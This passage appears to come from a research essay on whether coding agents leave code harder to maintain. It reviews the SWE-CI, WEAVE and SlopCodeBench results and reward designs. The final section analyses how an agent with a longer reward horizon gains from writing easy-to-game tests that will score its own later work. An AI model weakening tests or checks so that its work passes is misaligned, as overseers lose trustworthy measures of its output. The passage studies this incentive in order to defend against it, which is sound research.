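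The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate, but they increasingly broke old ones and didn't repair them fast enough. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* similarly found that most of the loss on later tasks came with code that already failed earlier tests. Much of the drop from 80 to 38 per cent may therefore consist of ordinary bugs that nobody fixed, so it may be weaker evidence of unmaintainable code than it seems.

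*SWE-CI* builds 100 tasks from the development histories of 68 projects, each task spanning 233 days and 71 commits on average. One agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. Another changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models tested broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

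When the researchers gave later rounds more weight in the score, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Models from the same company tended to move in the same direction. The researchers conjecture that the companies train their models differently.

This pattern would be consistent with some companies using a longer reward horizon, but it could also come from different training data, or from models that make slower progress in the early rounds and break less. The weights are used in the evaluation, not in training.

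### Rewarding later tasks during training

The direct test would be a training run that rewards an agent's patch based on how well later tasks go on the same code. Published runs of this kind are hard to find.

*WEAVE* (2026) comes closer than the usual all-or-nothing reward. It builds tasks from the history of real projects in which some parts depend on others, and trains agents with this reward:

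R = λ₁·(share of functional tests passed) + λ₂·(graph credit) + λ₃·(whole task solved) − λ₄·(old tests broken)

The λs set the weight of each term. Graph credit rewards partial progress, and a later part earns credit only if the parts it depends on are in place. This gives the agent a reason to get the earlier parts right. But all four terms come from tests on a single patch, and the agent knows the whole task when it starts. The reward still ends with the task, so later requests don't affect it.

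A benchmark like *SlopCodeBench* could in principle serve as the training environment for the missing test, because agents build on their own code and can't see the benchmark's tests. But no model has ever solved one of its problems completely, so if the usual all-or-nothing reward covered a whole problem, every run would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing. The trainer would have to give credit for each checkpoint or start with shorter, easier series of checkpoints.

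### Who writes the later tests

For now, the argument that a longer horizon improves maintainability is based on the payoffs, not on a training result. In those payoffs, a longer horizon helps only if the follow-up has a sound check.

An agent with a longer horizon may also weaken the later check itself, as with the easy tests in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. In the invoice job, suppose that today's task has a sound check, that both tasks count in full, and that tests the agent writes today will score the follow-up. If it writes thorough tests, its best option is to share the parser, for a total reward of 1.3. If it writes tests that are easy to game, it can paste the parser and get 1.7. The longer horizon therefore adds 0.4 to the agent's reward for writing bad tests, and the agent still pastes the parser. An agent rewarded only for today's task gets 0.8 for pasting the parser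 regardless of which tests it writes, so it gains nothing by writing bad ones.

Agents write tests for their own patches, and projects keep those tests, so a trainer who joins several tasks into one episode could create this incentive by accident. It is safer to finalize the follow-up tests before the agent starts the first task and keep them where it can't read or edit them.
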